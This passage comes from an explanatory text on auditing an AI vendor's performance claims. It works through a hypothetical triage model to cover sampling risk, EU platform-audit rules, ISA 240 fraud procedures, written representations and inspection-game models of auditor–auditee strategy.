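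The auditor should also choose a plan before seeing any results. Suppose the auditor tests 103 cases, finds one miss, and decides to test another 77 and pass the claim if they are all clean. Testing 180 cases and allowing one miss would have been acceptable if planned from the start, with a detection risk of 12.3%. But this auditor would also have passed the claim if the first 103 cases had been clean, and that extra chance to pass raises the detection risk to 18%.

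### What the calculation assumes

These sample sizes are right only if the auditor draws from a complete population, selects at random, labels every case correctly and tests a model that has not changed. They also assume a population much larger than the sample, but this matters less because a smaller population only reduces the number of cases needed. AI systems make all four main assumptions harder to meet.

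The vendor's list may omit missed patients who were later treated elsewhere. If the list has 10,000 urgent cases, including 150 misses (1.5%), but omits another 100 missed patients, the true rate is 250 out of 10,100, or about 2.5%. A larger sample from the list would not correct this error, because the rate within the list is 1.5%. The auditor could instead sample from all arrivals and find out what happened to each sampled patient. If one arrival in ten is urgent, the auditor would have to review about 1,030 patients to find 103 urgent ones.

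A random sample may be unrepresentative if it comes from only one site. Suppose 30 hospitals of equal size use the model. It misses 20% of urgent cases at three of them, where staff have changed its settings, and none at the other 27, so the overall miss rate is 2%. A random sample of 103 urgent cases from all 30 hospitals would contain no misses about one time in eight. If an auditor instead picked one hospital at random to save on travel and tested 103 urgent cases there, they would find no misses nine times in ten. Personalisation causes the same problem on online platforms. A recommender system may behave well for most users and badly for one small group, so testing with a few ordinary accounts could miss the bad behaviour.

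Labelling mistakes also raise detection risk. If the auditor's nurses overlook one real miss in five, a 2% miss rate looks like 1.6%, and the chance that 103 cases appear clean rises from 12.5% to about 19%. The auditor could compensate by testing 129 cases if it knew how often the nurses made this mistake. Mistakes in the other direction could be worse for the 0.1% claim. Wrongly labelling 0.5% of 2,079 cases as misses would produce about ten false misses, compared with about two real ones at a 0.1% miss rate.

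The model may also change during the year. If the vendor released 40 versions, a random sample of 103 cases contains fewer than three per version on average. That sample could support a claim about the whole year but not about the current version. The miss rate can also change without an update because of drift, which is a change in the cases a model receives or in how they relate to the right answer. A winter flu epidemic might fill emergency departments with patients whose symptoms hide more serious conditions. An auditor who sampled only from the summer would not see the effect.

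Finally, a model may do better in a test environment than in a hospital. Suppose it misses 1% of urgent patients when their records are complete and 15% when the blood pressure reading is missing, which happens with one urgent patient in ten. Its miss rate in the hospital is then 2.4%. If the vendor's test environment fills in every reading, the auditor will measure a miss rate of about 1%. Testing the model on live patients would solve this but could endanger them. A safer alternative is to run a copy of the model on live data without showing its rankings to nurses, although this would not reveal how nurses respond to them.

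### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Sampling risk is the chance that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than applying the same test to every case would. Non-sampling risk is the chance that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as an incomplete list, a bad label or an unrealistic test environment. The 0.98ⁿ formula measures only sampling risk.

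Testing more cases reduces sampling risk but can make a non-sampling error more convincing. In the example with missing blood pressure readings, the claim is false, but the test environment makes the model appear to have a miss rate of 1%. The 103-case test would pass the model about 36% of the time, and the 741-case test about 87%, because the larger test is better at passing models with a 1% miss rate.

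Detection risk in the audit risk formula has to cover both sampling and non-sampling error. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some fault in the records or the test setting would hide a material misstatement however many cases the auditor tested. With 103 cases, detection risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.125, or about 0.17. The auditor could lower it to 0.125 by testing 126 cases. But if the chance of such a fault were 12.5% or more, no sample would be large enough, and the auditor would have to improve the records, labels or test setting instead.

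Nobody can calculate that 5% from the sample, but the auditor can look for evidence about it by having a second group of nurses relabel some cases, comparing the vendor's list with the hospitals' own arrival counts, or running the same patients through both the test environment and the live system. Some of these checks may be a better use of money than testing another hundred cases.

### Article 12 and sampling in EU platform audits

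In EU platform audits, Article 12 of Regulation 2024/436 requires the auditor to choose the sample size and method to minimise detection risk, "without interference by the audited provider". The recitals also rule out influence through contract terms or incentives. A platform therefore could not press its auditor to sample a quiet month or limit the number of posts in the sample.

The auditor still depends on the platform, which holds the data the auditor samples and must provide explanations and staff. An engineer may have to explain how a recommender system groups its users before the auditor can sample sensibly from each group. Article 12 leaves the choice of groups to the auditor, but it can't guarantee that the engineer's explanation is correct or that the platform's data are complete. If the platform falsified the data, the auditor could be misled even when free to choose every item.

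Article 12 also requires a representative sample. Where appropriate, the auditor must consider the whole audited period, changes to the service or its context, personalisation, other divisions in the data, and concerns about particular groups such as minors. In a recital, the Commission suggests sampling from the different groups of users that personalisation creates, or stating the margin of error and justifying why it is acceptable.

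The triage example in which the model missed 14% of 400 children shows why sampling children separately can matter. A random sample of 103 from all 10,000 urgent cases would include about four children, and there is about a 55% chance that the model missed none of those four. To test the 2% limit for children alone at the same detection risk, the auditor would need to sample about 90 of the 400.

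The auditor must justify its sample size and method in the report, but the regulation doesn't require statistical sampling or set a minimum sample size, confidence level or margin of error.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared how sampling was handled in 19 of the first reports under the Digital Services Act, which included both platforms' own risk assessments and independent audits. The reports differed widely in method and in how much they disclosed. KPMG's auditors mostly sampled at random and took larger samples when the control they were testing carried more risk. Deloitte's auditors combined statistical and non-statistical methods, and mentioned mathematical models for choosing sample sizes but did not name the models.

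EY disclosed more than the other large firms. For example, it tested 25 items from a population of more than 250. For smaller populations, it tested 10% of the items, with a minimum of five. If it found an exception in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items.

Rules like EY's are easy to apply, but samples this small can reliably detect only fairly common faults. If 5% of a large population were faulty, a random sample of 25 items would include no faulty ones about 28% of the time. If five items in a population of 50 were faulty, a sample of five would include none of them about 58% of the time. Such samples may be adequate for testing a control when the auditor has other evidence, but they are far too small to support the triage vendor's 2% claim. Adding items after an exception also raises detection risk, as in the triage example, unless the auditor allowed for it when planning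 the sample.

EY's method checks whether each item has a certain attribute, such as being valid or correct. Sekwenz and colleagues also object that the reports don't specify the attributes or connect them to the audit criteria, and that the results may go out of date if the system changes quickly.

They single out Snapchat's as the best example among the platforms' own risk assessments. Snapchat samples public content at random every day to estimate how much of it breaks the rules, and states a margin of error of ±5%. If that means five percentage points, it could be precise enough to monitor a common problem but is too wide to support a claim about a 2% miss rate. YouTube also uses random samples to estimate how many violations its automated systems fail to detect, but does not give the sample size.

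The main recommendation is to draw separate samples for each kind of risk. An auditor looking at election misinformation should take several samples at relevant times, such as the weeks before a vote, and cover every EU member state and its languages. At least two people should then classify each post independently, using a written codebook for that risk. The auditor should measure how often they agree, refer disagreements to a team of experts, and document all its choices in the report.

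The paper also distinguishes samples of posts as users upload them from samples of what remains after moderation. An auditor needs the first kind to see what problems reach the platform, and the second to see what moderators failed to remove. Samples that outsiders collect later can miss many posts that have since disappeared. The paper cites a study by Pfeffer and colleagues in which the amount of data still available fell by about 2% a month over the first 18 months after publication. At that rate, an auditor who waited a year to collect posts would miss about a fifth of them, and the deleted posts may well include a disproportionate number of violations.

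These recommendations address several assumptions behind the sample size formula. Sampling by language and period makes it harder to overlook a group or a change in the system, and having two people classify each post catches careless labelling. However, two people using the same mistaken codebook would agree on wrong answers. The method could also be expensive. Testing 103 posts for each of the Digital Services Act's four categories of systemic risk in each of the 27 member states would take 11,124 posts and more than 22,000 classifications. Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge that resources may limit an audit. They did not try the method on a platform, so they did not measure how much it would reduce detection risk.

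### The IAASB's proposals on evidence

In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three of its standards for audits of financial statements: ISA 330 on responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The consultation is open until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards. The board thinks auditors should have at least 18 months after approval to prepare, so the changes would probably not take effect before 2029. They would not apply to the triage engagement, which falls under ISAE 3000, but its auditor could borrow ideas from them.

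The IAASB chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, summarises the three draft standards. For digital evidence, the main change is in ISA 500. Auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, while the current standard only requires them to consider it. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability. Auditors would use judgement to decide which attributes matter for a particular test. They would then have to obtain evidence of reliability by testing the controls over the information or through other procedures.

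The draft would also count data as a company's own information if the company obtained it from outside and then processed it in its own systems. If the same approach applied to the triage vendor, hospital records that it had imported into its database would count as the vendor's information. The auditor would have to check whether the import had lost or altered anything, and could not treat the records as outside evidence just because they came from hospitals.

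Another proposal would delete a passage in ISA 200 about accepting records and documents as genuine. Auditors would still not need to consider the authenticity of every record, which would be impossible with a log of millions of entries. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor applies audit procedures to it, so a log would not count as evidence merely because the auditee provided it.

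The revised ISA 520 would make analytical comparisons more exact. An auditor using one to detect material misstatements would need an expectation precise enough to reveal them, and would have to set in advance how large a difference to accept without investigating. That threshold could not exceed performance materiality, which auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they don't find. Before looking at the hospital data in the triage example, an auditor following this approach would have to decide how large a gap between reported misses and intensive care admissions to accept without investigating.

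ISA 330 currently requires auditors to carry out substantive procedures, which look for misstatements directly, on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk. The AUASB reports that the draft revision would drop this requirement and let auditors respond to some risks by testing controls alone, provided the controls reduce the risk to an acceptably low level and the inherent risk is neither significant nor near the top of the range. The draft also includes guidance on how new technologies might affect whether automated controls work consistently. This could matter if a company used a language model to check its invoices, since one correct answer would be weak evidence that the model would give the same answer next time.

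## Mistakes, fraud and the auditor's response

Wrong information from an auditee can result from error or fraud, and the difference is intent. The revised text of ISA 240, the international standard on fraud in financial audits, defines fraud as an intentional act "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage" (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, 2025). The auditor looks for signs of fraud but does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

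A material misstatement counts the same whatever caused it. If the triage model missed 3% of urgent cases and the vendor reported 2%, hospitals have the same wrong figure whether the vendor's staff miscounted or lied. Intent still matters, because people who commit fraud usually try to hide it, and tests that are good at finding errors may miss it. Intent also affects what the auditor must do next, because a lie casts doubt on everything else the same person supplied, while a counting error may affect only one figure.

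ISA 240 states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error. The risk is higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can often alter records and override the controls that restrain other staff. The auditor must still seek reasonable assurance that there is no material fraud, and the difficulty of detecting it does not justify accepting unpersuasive evidence.

### How an AI auditee's information goes wrong

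Information about an AI system can be wrong because of an honest mistake, a careless omission, selective disclosure or fabrication. The triage vendor example could illustrate each of these, again with hypothetical figures.

- **Honest mistake.** An engineer means to test version 3.2 of the model, which hospitals use, but loads version 3.1 because the file names are nearly identical. The test gives a miss rate of 1.8%, while version 3.2 misses 3%.
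- **Careless omission.** The support desk logs incidents that hospitals report by email but not those they report by phone. Nobody means to hide anything, but nobody checks whether the log is complete either.
- **Selective disclosure.** The vendor runs six tests and shows the auditor only the best result.
- **Fabrication.** The model missed 260 of 10,000 urgent cases. A manager edits the log so that 60 of those patients appear to have been ranked as urgent, which brings the miss rate down to exactly 2%.

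Selective disclosure can mislead even if every document is accurate. Suppose a vendor runs six tests, each on a separate random sample of 500 urgent cases, and discloses only the best result. If the true miss rate is 3%, a single test has about an 11% chance of showing a miss rate of 2% or less, but there is about a 52% chance that at least one of the six will. Leaving out the other five tests is fraud if staff wanted to mislead the auditor, but an error if they sincerely believed those tests were faulty.

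The auditor often cannot tell from its evidence whether a problem is a mistake or fraud. Suppose it finds that the vendor's only test report for the year is for version 3.1, although hospitals were using version 3.2. The engineer may have loaded the wrong file, or tested the right version and forgotten to update the version number in the report. The vendor may have tested both versions and held back the worse result, or somebody may have written the report without running a test.

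If the test server's history shows no test on the date of the report, fabrication becomes more likely, although the engineer may have used another machine. If it shows a test of version 3.2 from the day before and the vendor has supplied no report of that test, selective disclosure becomes more likely, although the test may simply have crashed.

The direction of the errors is another clue to whether they were deliberate. If honest errors were equally likely to raise or lower the miss rate, eight independent errors would all lower it only once in 256 times. However, some honest errors always change the rate in the same direction. Failing to log phone complaints, for example, can only make the reported number of misses too low.

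### What ISA 240 requires

Professional scepticism means having a questioning attitude and watching for contradictory evidence and signs of error or fraud. ISA 240 requires the auditor to maintain it throughout the audit. The auditor must investigate when managers, directors, internal auditors or other staff give inconsistent answers, or when there is reason to think that a record is not authentic.

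The auditor must also look for fraud risk factors, which are events or conditions that create an incentive or pressure to commit fraud, provide an opportunity for it, or indicate an attitude that would justify it. Auditors call these three the fraud triangle. At the triage vendor, a large contract might depend on a miss rate of 2% or less (incentive), one manager might be able to edit the log without anyone else's approval (opportunity), and staff might tell themselves that the disputed patients were not urgent (rationalisation). These conditions don't prove fraud, but they help the auditor decide where to look. The auditor must treat any fraud risk it identifies as a significant risk.

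The auditor must treat management override of controls as a fraud risk in every audit, however honest the managers seem. This works like a presumption that the auditor cannot rebut. ISA 240 uses the word "presumption" for a separate rule, under which the auditor presumes a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue. The auditor can rebut that presumption in limited circumstances.

Because of the risk of override, the auditor must always test journal entries and other adjustments to the accounts, review accounting estimates for signs of bias, and ask whether significant unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose. These checks have rough equivalents at the triage vendor:

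- Manual changes to patient labels resemble adjustments to the accounts. The auditor would get a complete list and look closely at changes made near the end of the year, such as the December recheck that removed 15 of 210 misses.
- The vendor's estimate of misses among patients sent home resembles an accounting estimate. The auditor could compare last year's estimate with what hospitals later found out.
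- A decision to exclude one hospital a week before publishing the miss rate resembles an unusual transaction. The auditor would ask for the reason and compare the rate with and without that hospital.

The auditor must also make some of its procedures unpredictable. It might ask for records from a hospital it has never sampled, or arrive in March when the vendor expects it in January.

The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains why the 2025 revision of ISA 240 removed two passages. One allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The other referred to the auditor's past experience of the honesty of the company's managers and directors. The IAASB's staff write that these passages could undermine scepticism, and that auditors should approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". The general principle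 about genuine records remained in ISA 200, although the IAASB has since proposed deleting it.

The IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) also summarises the requirements that the revision added. Auditors must learn how the company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one. They must design their procedures without favouring evidence that supports management or avoiding evidence that contradicts it. Before finishing, they must consider whether their assessment of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence. A new section sets out what to do about suspected fraud.

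The revised standard takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company whose financial year starts in January, it will first apply to the audit of the 2027 accounts. The IAASB (2025) encourages countries to consider adopting it earlier. The British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, has the same start date, as does the Australian version issued by the AUASB (2025).

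### What carries over to ISAE 3000

ISA 240 applies only to audits of financial statements. It would bind the auditor of the triage vendor's accounts, but not the auditor of its 2% claim, who works under ISAE 3000. The table compares the two standards.

| Matter | ISA 240 (Revised) | ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional scepticism | Required | Required |
| Questions about fraud | Ask managers, directors, internal auditors and other appropriate staff | Ask the appropriate parties whether they know of any actual, suspected or alleged intentional misstatement |
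| Inconsistent or doubtful evidence | Investigate | Decide what further work would resolve it, and consider the effect on the rest of the engagement |
| Fraud triangle | Look for all three elements | No requirement, though guidance on planning mentions the relevance of fraud risk |
| Management override | Treat as a fraud risk in every audit and carry out set tests | No equivalent requirement |
| Unpredictable procedures | Required | Guidance warns against making procedures too predictable by discussing them with the auditee |
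| Telling those in charge about suspected fraud | Required, unless the law forbids it | Consider whether to tell them |

ISAE 3000 does not require the auditor to assume that managers might override controls. This matters a good deal for AI claims, because the manager responsible for a model's miss rate may also control the log, the labels and the test server. An auditor can still apply ISA 240's approach voluntarily, and probably should for the triage vendor.

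The July 2022 edition of ISAE 3000 also keeps guidance like the passages that ISA 240 has dropped. ISAE 3000 lets the auditor accept records as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them, and does not expect the auditor to disregard past experience of people's honesty. The auditor must still remain sceptical when they believe people are honest, and consider whether information is reliable. Assuming that an AI system's logs are genuine is a risky starting point, because an altered database entry can look exactly like an original one.

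### Responding to a discrepancy

Suppose the triage vendor reports 170 misses among 10,000 urgent cases at 30 hospitals of equal size. The auditor compares the vendor's log with an independent source, the hospitals' own records. For six hospitals, the log lists 34 missed patients, and the hospitals' records list the same 34 plus 19 more. Hospitals can make mistakes too, so the auditor checks the extra cases against the criteria. Four of the 19 were not urgent, which leaves 15 misses that the vendor did not count.

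The auditor then asks people in different jobs to explain the gap, preferably before they can agree on an answer. The support desk says it forwarded every complaint to the data team, and the data team says it never received these 15. The auditor checks the emails and finds 11 of the 15 reached the data team. Somebody may have lied, or may have overlooked the messages and forgotten them.

Next, the auditor extends its procedures to the other 24 hospitals. If the six are typical, the vendor left out about 75 misses in total and the true miss rate is about 2.4%. The auditor should also look for other kinds of omissions, such as deleted test results, and should not tell the data team in advance which records it will check.

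An auditor who finds fraud must also reassess evidence already accepted from the same source. If a full inbox blocked messages in August, the problem may be limited to that month's complaints. If someone on the data team deleted the complaints, the auditor has to reconsider every label, exclusion and explanation that person supplied. If the second team was involved, its label checks may be worthless, and the auditor can no longer put control risk at 0.5. In a financial audit, ISA 240 requires the auditor to reconsider earlier evidence after finding a misstatement due to fraud, and to consider the effect on previous years' audits where relevant.

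If the vendor carries out its own investigation, ISA 240 requires the auditor to evaluate whether that investigation and any remedies are appropriate. An investigation led by the head of data would not be appropriate if the head of data were a suspect. The auditor can stop looking into a matter once its first inquiries show it to be "clearly inconsequential", such as an employee claiming a false taxi fare.

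Finally, ISA 240 requires the auditor to tell an appropriate level of management promptly about suspected fraud. If the suspicion involves managers or employees with significant roles in internal control, the auditor must also tell the board or its equivalent. If managers are suspected, the auditor must discuss with the board what further work the audit needs. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor decides whether to communicate suspected fraud, and to whom. Laws or ethical rules may require the auditor to report the matter to an outside authority, but confidentiality duties may prevent this, and some laws forbid warning the suspect.

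### Written representations

Near the end of the engagement, the auditor asks senior managers or directors to sign a written representation. Under ISAE 3000, they must state that they have provided all the relevant information they know of, and confirm the measurement against the criteria. At the triage vendor, this would mean confirming the miss rate and stating that the claim reflects all relevant matters. The auditor can request further statements, such as that the vendor has disclosed every test it ran on the model. ISA 240 requires managers to state that they have disclosed any fraud or suspected fraud that affects the company and involves managers or key control staff, including allegations from current or former employees.

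These written statements are necessary because some facts are hard to establish otherwise. The auditor can examine the tests it knows about, but only the vendor's staff know whether there were others. A written statement also prevents misunderstandings about what someone said in a meeting, and it makes a later claim that an omission was accidental less believable. If a manager refuses to sign, the refusal is useful evidence for the auditor.

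But the IAASB does not accept a written representation as enough evidence on its own about anything it covers. Even a reliable one does not reduce the other evidence that the auditor needs. People who are honestly mistaken will sign, and so will most people who are lying. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the vendor's claim is materially wrong, and that vendors with correct claims always sign while those with wrong claims sign 95% of the time. After the vendor signs, the chance that its claim is wrong falls only to 38.8%. (These figures are illustrative.)

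The auditor must check whether the signed statement fits the other evidence and whether the signer is likely to know the facts. A chief executive who has never seen the test server, for example, is unlikely to know how many tests it ran. If the auditor has enough doubt about the signer's competence, integrity or diligence, it must discuss the problem with the appropriate parties, reconsider the other evidence and decide whether to change its conclusion.

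### Reasonable doubts in EU platform audits

EU rules on platform audits require an auditor with "reasonable doubts" about information, particularly information from the provider, to adapt its methods to get the evidence it needs (Regulation 2024/436, Article 10(3)). The duty applies even if the auditor does not suspect fraud, since an honest but confused explanation can also raise doubts.

Article 10(4) lists circumstances that count as raising reasonable doubts:

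- The auditor's professional judgement and scepticism lead it to doubt the information, including information about the provider's internal controls.
- Outside sources point to audit risks. Examples are reports from the European Board for Digital Services, guidance from the European Commission and audit reports under codes of conduct.
- Events during the audit, such as a crisis, mean that the provider must do more to comply.

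Under Article 10(5), an auditor who has reasonable doubts about compliance with an obligation must test that compliance directly, including by testing algorithmic systems, in addition to performing the procedures required in every audit. The regulation defines tests as measurements, experiments or other checks.

Suppose a video platform tells its auditor that recent searches have the most influence on what its recommender system shows. The auditor analyses the logs and finds that viewing time predicts the recommendations much better. This gives the auditor reasonable doubts about the disclosure, so it must test the system. It could compare the recommendations for pairs of accounts with identical searches but different viewing times. If the recommendations differed widely, while changing the searches had little effect, the disclosure would probably be wrong.

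The duty is weak because it depends on the auditor first noticing a reason for doubt. The circumstance based on professional judgement is also nearly circular, because under it doubts arise when the auditor's judgement leads it to have them. If a provider's explanations and logs are consistent but false, and no outside source contradicts them, nothing may trigger the duty. The auditor can still test whenever it considers this necessary, and waiting for a contradiction would be unwise for an important algorithm.

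If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, Article 8(8) requires it to explain why in the report. It does not have to pass or fail the platform based on evidence it does not trust.

### Modified conclusions and withdrawal

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor's conclusion depends on whether the claim is wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond specific parts of the claim, involve a substantial proportion of it, or concern a disclosure fundamental to users' understanding.

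| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the claim is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

An auditor can give a **qualified conclusion** when a figure is misstated or when the auditor cannot check it. Suppose the triage vendor publishes separate miss rates for ten groups of patients and understates only the rate for children, at 7% instead of 14%. The auditor could conclude that the figures are fairly stated except for the children's rate. If the vendor had instead lost the children's records, the auditor could make an exception for that rate because there was no way to check it.

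An **adverse conclusion** would be appropriate if the vendor had tested the wrong model version for all ten groups and the auditor's own tests showed that the version in use missed far more patients in every group.

A **disclaimer of conclusion** means that the auditor gives no conclusion because too much evidence is missing. Suppose the company that hosts the triage model refuses to release its logs, and neither the vendor nor the hospitals have another record of the rankings. The auditor then cannot tell whether the miss rate is 1% or 10%. Losing one source does not by itself justify a disclaimer, because the auditor may be able to get the same evidence elsewhere, such as from hospital copies of the rankings.

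Fabricated evidence can lead to either an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. If a vendor claims that its model misses fewer than 2% of urgent cases and fakes its log, but hospital records show a true miss rate of 6%, the claim is wrong and the auditor gives an adverse conclusion. If no reliable record survives, a disclaimer is more appropriate, because the auditor knows that the log is false but not whether the claim is. The claim could still be true, since a vendor might fake records because it forgot to keep the real ones. If the auditor finds both a material misstatement and a gap in the evidence, it must describe both in its report.

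**Withdrawal** means that the auditor leaves the engagement without giving a conclusion. ISAE 3000 allows this when evidence is missing, if the law permits it. For example, the auditor might withdraw if the vendor's chief executive ordered staff to delete test results and the board refused to investigate, because the auditor could no longer trust anything the vendor supplied. ISA 240 similarly tells the auditor of a company's accounts to consider withdrawing when fraud or suspected fraud creates exceptional circumstances that call into question whether the auditor can continue.

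If the auditor can show that a claim is wrong, ISAE 3000 requires a qualified or adverse conclusion, so the auditor would not normally withdraw. A hospital would learn from an adverse conclusion that the claimed miss rate is false, but it might learn nothing from a withdrawal. In a financial audit, an auditor that withdraws must discuss its reasons with management and the board, and find out whether it has to report them to whoever appointed it or to a regulator. If the law forbids withdrawal, the auditor must consider disclaiming an opinion instead.

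## Why deliberate concealment is harder to audit than error

Deliberate concealment is harder to audit than error because a manager who is hiding misses can find out what the auditor usually looks at and adapt. A fault in the triage vendor's software that drops every miss at night will do so whichever records the auditor asks for.

Suppose the vendor's log is wrong for 3 of its 30 hospitals and the auditor checks 10. (These figures are illustrative.) If the auditor picks the 10 at random, it has about a 28% chance of missing all three. An auditor who always visited the 10 nearest hospitals would do about as well against an honest error unrelated to distance. But if a manager who knew this habit had falsified the records for those three hospitals, the auditor would almost certainly miss them. According to *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process* (Cook, 1996), auditors recognised as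 early as 1933 that a dishonest auditee could exploit an overly systematic sampling plan.

### How concealment links the three risks

Concealment can raise all three parts of the audit risk formula at once. A manager who wants to report a false miss rate makes a misstatement more likely, which raises inherent risk. The manager may be able to overrule the second team that rechecks labels, which raises control risk. The manager may also prepare the records that the auditor tests, which raises detection risk.

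Suppose 1,000 vendors each make a claim, and 100 of them are concealing something.

| | 900 honest vendors | 100 concealing vendors | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Control risk | 0.4 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Detection risk | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.043 |

The auditor would wrongly pass 18 claims from honest vendors and 80 from concealing ones, so audit risk is 9.8%. Multiplying the averages gives only 4.3%.

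As in the earlier example with obvious and subtle errors, detection risk here covers only misstatements that got past the controls. There are 280 of these, 180 from honest vendors and 100 from concealing ones, and the auditor misses 98 of them, or 35%. But an auditor who had tried their tests only on honest mistakes would have estimated detection risk at 10%.

Shibano (1990), in *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities*, proposed calculating audit risk twice. As Cook explains, one calculation multiplies the inherent, control and detection risks for errors, and the other multiplies three separate risks for irregularities, meaning intentional misstatements. For irregularities, Shibano used game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The triage auditor could similarly record a low detection risk for miscounted patients and a much higher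 one for a falsified log.

Shibano assumed that managers could not override internal controls, but Cook points out that anyone committing a sufficiently large fraud must be able to do so. Shibano's method also requires the auditor to decide which calculation applies, and the auditor may choose wrongly. *Discussion of Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990) questioned his decision to take each side's gains and losses as given, and his assumptions about what the two sides know.

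### The inspection game

The inspection game is the simplest model of a contest between an auditor and a dishonest auditee. The auditee decides whether to misstate its claim, and the auditor decides whether to audit thoroughly or lightly. Neither knows the other's choice.

The auditee gains *g* from an undetected misstatement and loses *P* if caught. A thorough audit costs the auditor *c* more than a light one and always detects a misstatement, while a light audit never does. If the auditor misses a misstatement, it loses *L*, for instance through lawsuits and lost reputation. The table uses the illustrative values *g* = 4, *P* = 16, *c* = 1 and *L* = 20.

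| | Thorough audit | Light audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee misstates | Auditee −16, auditor −1 | Auditee +4, auditor −20 |
| Auditee tells the truth | Auditee 0, auditor −1 | Auditee 0, auditor 0 |

No fixed pair of choices by the auditor and auditee is stable. If the auditor were always thorough, the auditee would tell the truth, and the auditor could save money by doing light audits. But then the auditee would start misstating, and the auditor would have to be thorough again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

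If the auditor is thorough with probability *t*, the auditee can expect (1 − *t*)*g* − *tP* from misstating and zero from telling the truth. These are equal when

*t = g / (g + P) = 4 / 20 = 20%*

If the auditee misstates with probability *m*, a light audit costs the auditor *mL* on average and a thorough audit costs *c*. These are equal when

*m = c / L = 1 / 20 = 5%*

The auditor misses a misstatement when the auditee misstates and the audit is light, which happens 5% × 80% = 4% of the time. This audit risk depends on the choices of both the auditor and the auditee.

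A higher penalty can increase undetected misstatements. If *P* rises from 16 to 36, the rate of thorough audits falls from 20% to 10%, but the auditee still misstates 5% of the time, so undetected misstatements rise from 4% to 4.5%. With the higher penalty, the old rate of thorough audits would deter every misstatement, so the auditor saves money by doing fewer, until misstating is worthwhile again. The misstatement rate stays at 5% because it depends only on the auditor's costs, *c* and *L*. Halving the cost of a thorough audit, or doubling the auditor's loss from a missed misstatement, would reduce it to 2.5%.

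This result depends on the auditor being unable to commit to a plan. If the auditor could credibly promise to be thorough in a random 21% of its audits, the auditee would lose on average by misstating, so it would tell the truth. The auditor would spend an average of 0.21 per audit, compared with an expected cost of 1 in the equilibrium. Raising the penalty *P* to 36 would then help, because the auditor would need to be thorough in only 11% of its audits. Standards and regulators can provide some of this commitment by requiring work that an auditor might otherwise skip.

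The result also assumes that the auditor's loss does not depend on the auditee's penalty. If lawmakers raise penalties after a scandal, auditors who miss a misstatement may face larger claims too. With *P* at 36 and *L* at 40, the misstatement rate falls to 2.5%.

Finally, both sides have to know each other's gains and losses and reason correctly about them. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested this in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, with 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Participants earned money in a quiz, then some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Each person made 15 decisions under a low penalty and 15 under a high one. The high penalty reduced both theft and inspections, and had a stronger effect on theft. For perfectly rational players, the theory had predicted that it would cut inspections from 83%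 to 20% and leave theft at 50%.

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) found that when someone had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions, the opposite of what the simple game predicts. Potential offenders' beliefs about detection hardly changed with the sanction. Professional auditors and companies may behave differently from people in a laboratory, but these results are a good reason not to conclude that penalties for misstatement are useless.

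For AI systems, the most doubtful assumption is that a thorough audit always detects a misstatement. If it does so with probability *d*, the auditee misstates with probability *c* / (*dL*), and the auditor is thorough with probability *g* / (*d*(*g* + *P*)). If *d* is 0.5, the misstatement rate doubles to 10%, the auditor has to be thorough 40% of the time, and the rate of undetected misstatements doubles to 8%. If *d* is below 0.2, the auditee gains by misstating even when every audit is thorough.

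### Models closer to a real audit

In 1985, Fellingham and Newman published the first model of an audit as a strategic contest between a manager and an auditor. As Cook describes it, the manager chooses how much effort to put into internal controls, and the auditor chooses whether to pay to observe that effort before deciding whether to qualify the report. In some of their numerical examples, the best strategies involve choosing at random, as in the inspection game. The risks of wrongly passing and wrongly qualifying the accounts depend on what both sides do.

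The manager in this model is lazy rather than fraudulent, so some errors also depend on what the manager expects the audit to check. If the triage vendor's managers expected nobody to look at the label rechecks, they might stop paying for them, and honest mistakes would become more common. However, no one would be steering those mistakes away from the auditor's tests.

Fellingham, Newman and Patterson later developed a model in which the auditor also chooses a sample size. In one example, the auditor's best strategy was to choose at random between two sample sizes. So there may be no single best sample size against an auditee who can anticipate it. This supports ISA 240's requirement that auditors make some of their procedures unpredictable.

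In Cook's model, a manager can commit fraud while honest errors also occur, so the auditor has to divide its effort between the two. Making in-depth tests cheaper reduced fraud, but making ordinary substantive tests cheaper could increase it. In his numerical example, measures that reduced the risk of missing errors could increase the risk of missing fraud. Similarly, an auditor who improved its recount of the triage vendor's misses by cutting back on checks of who edited the log might become more likely to miss fraud. Some versions of the model also had more than one equilibrium, so the same costs could lead to different levels of audit risk.

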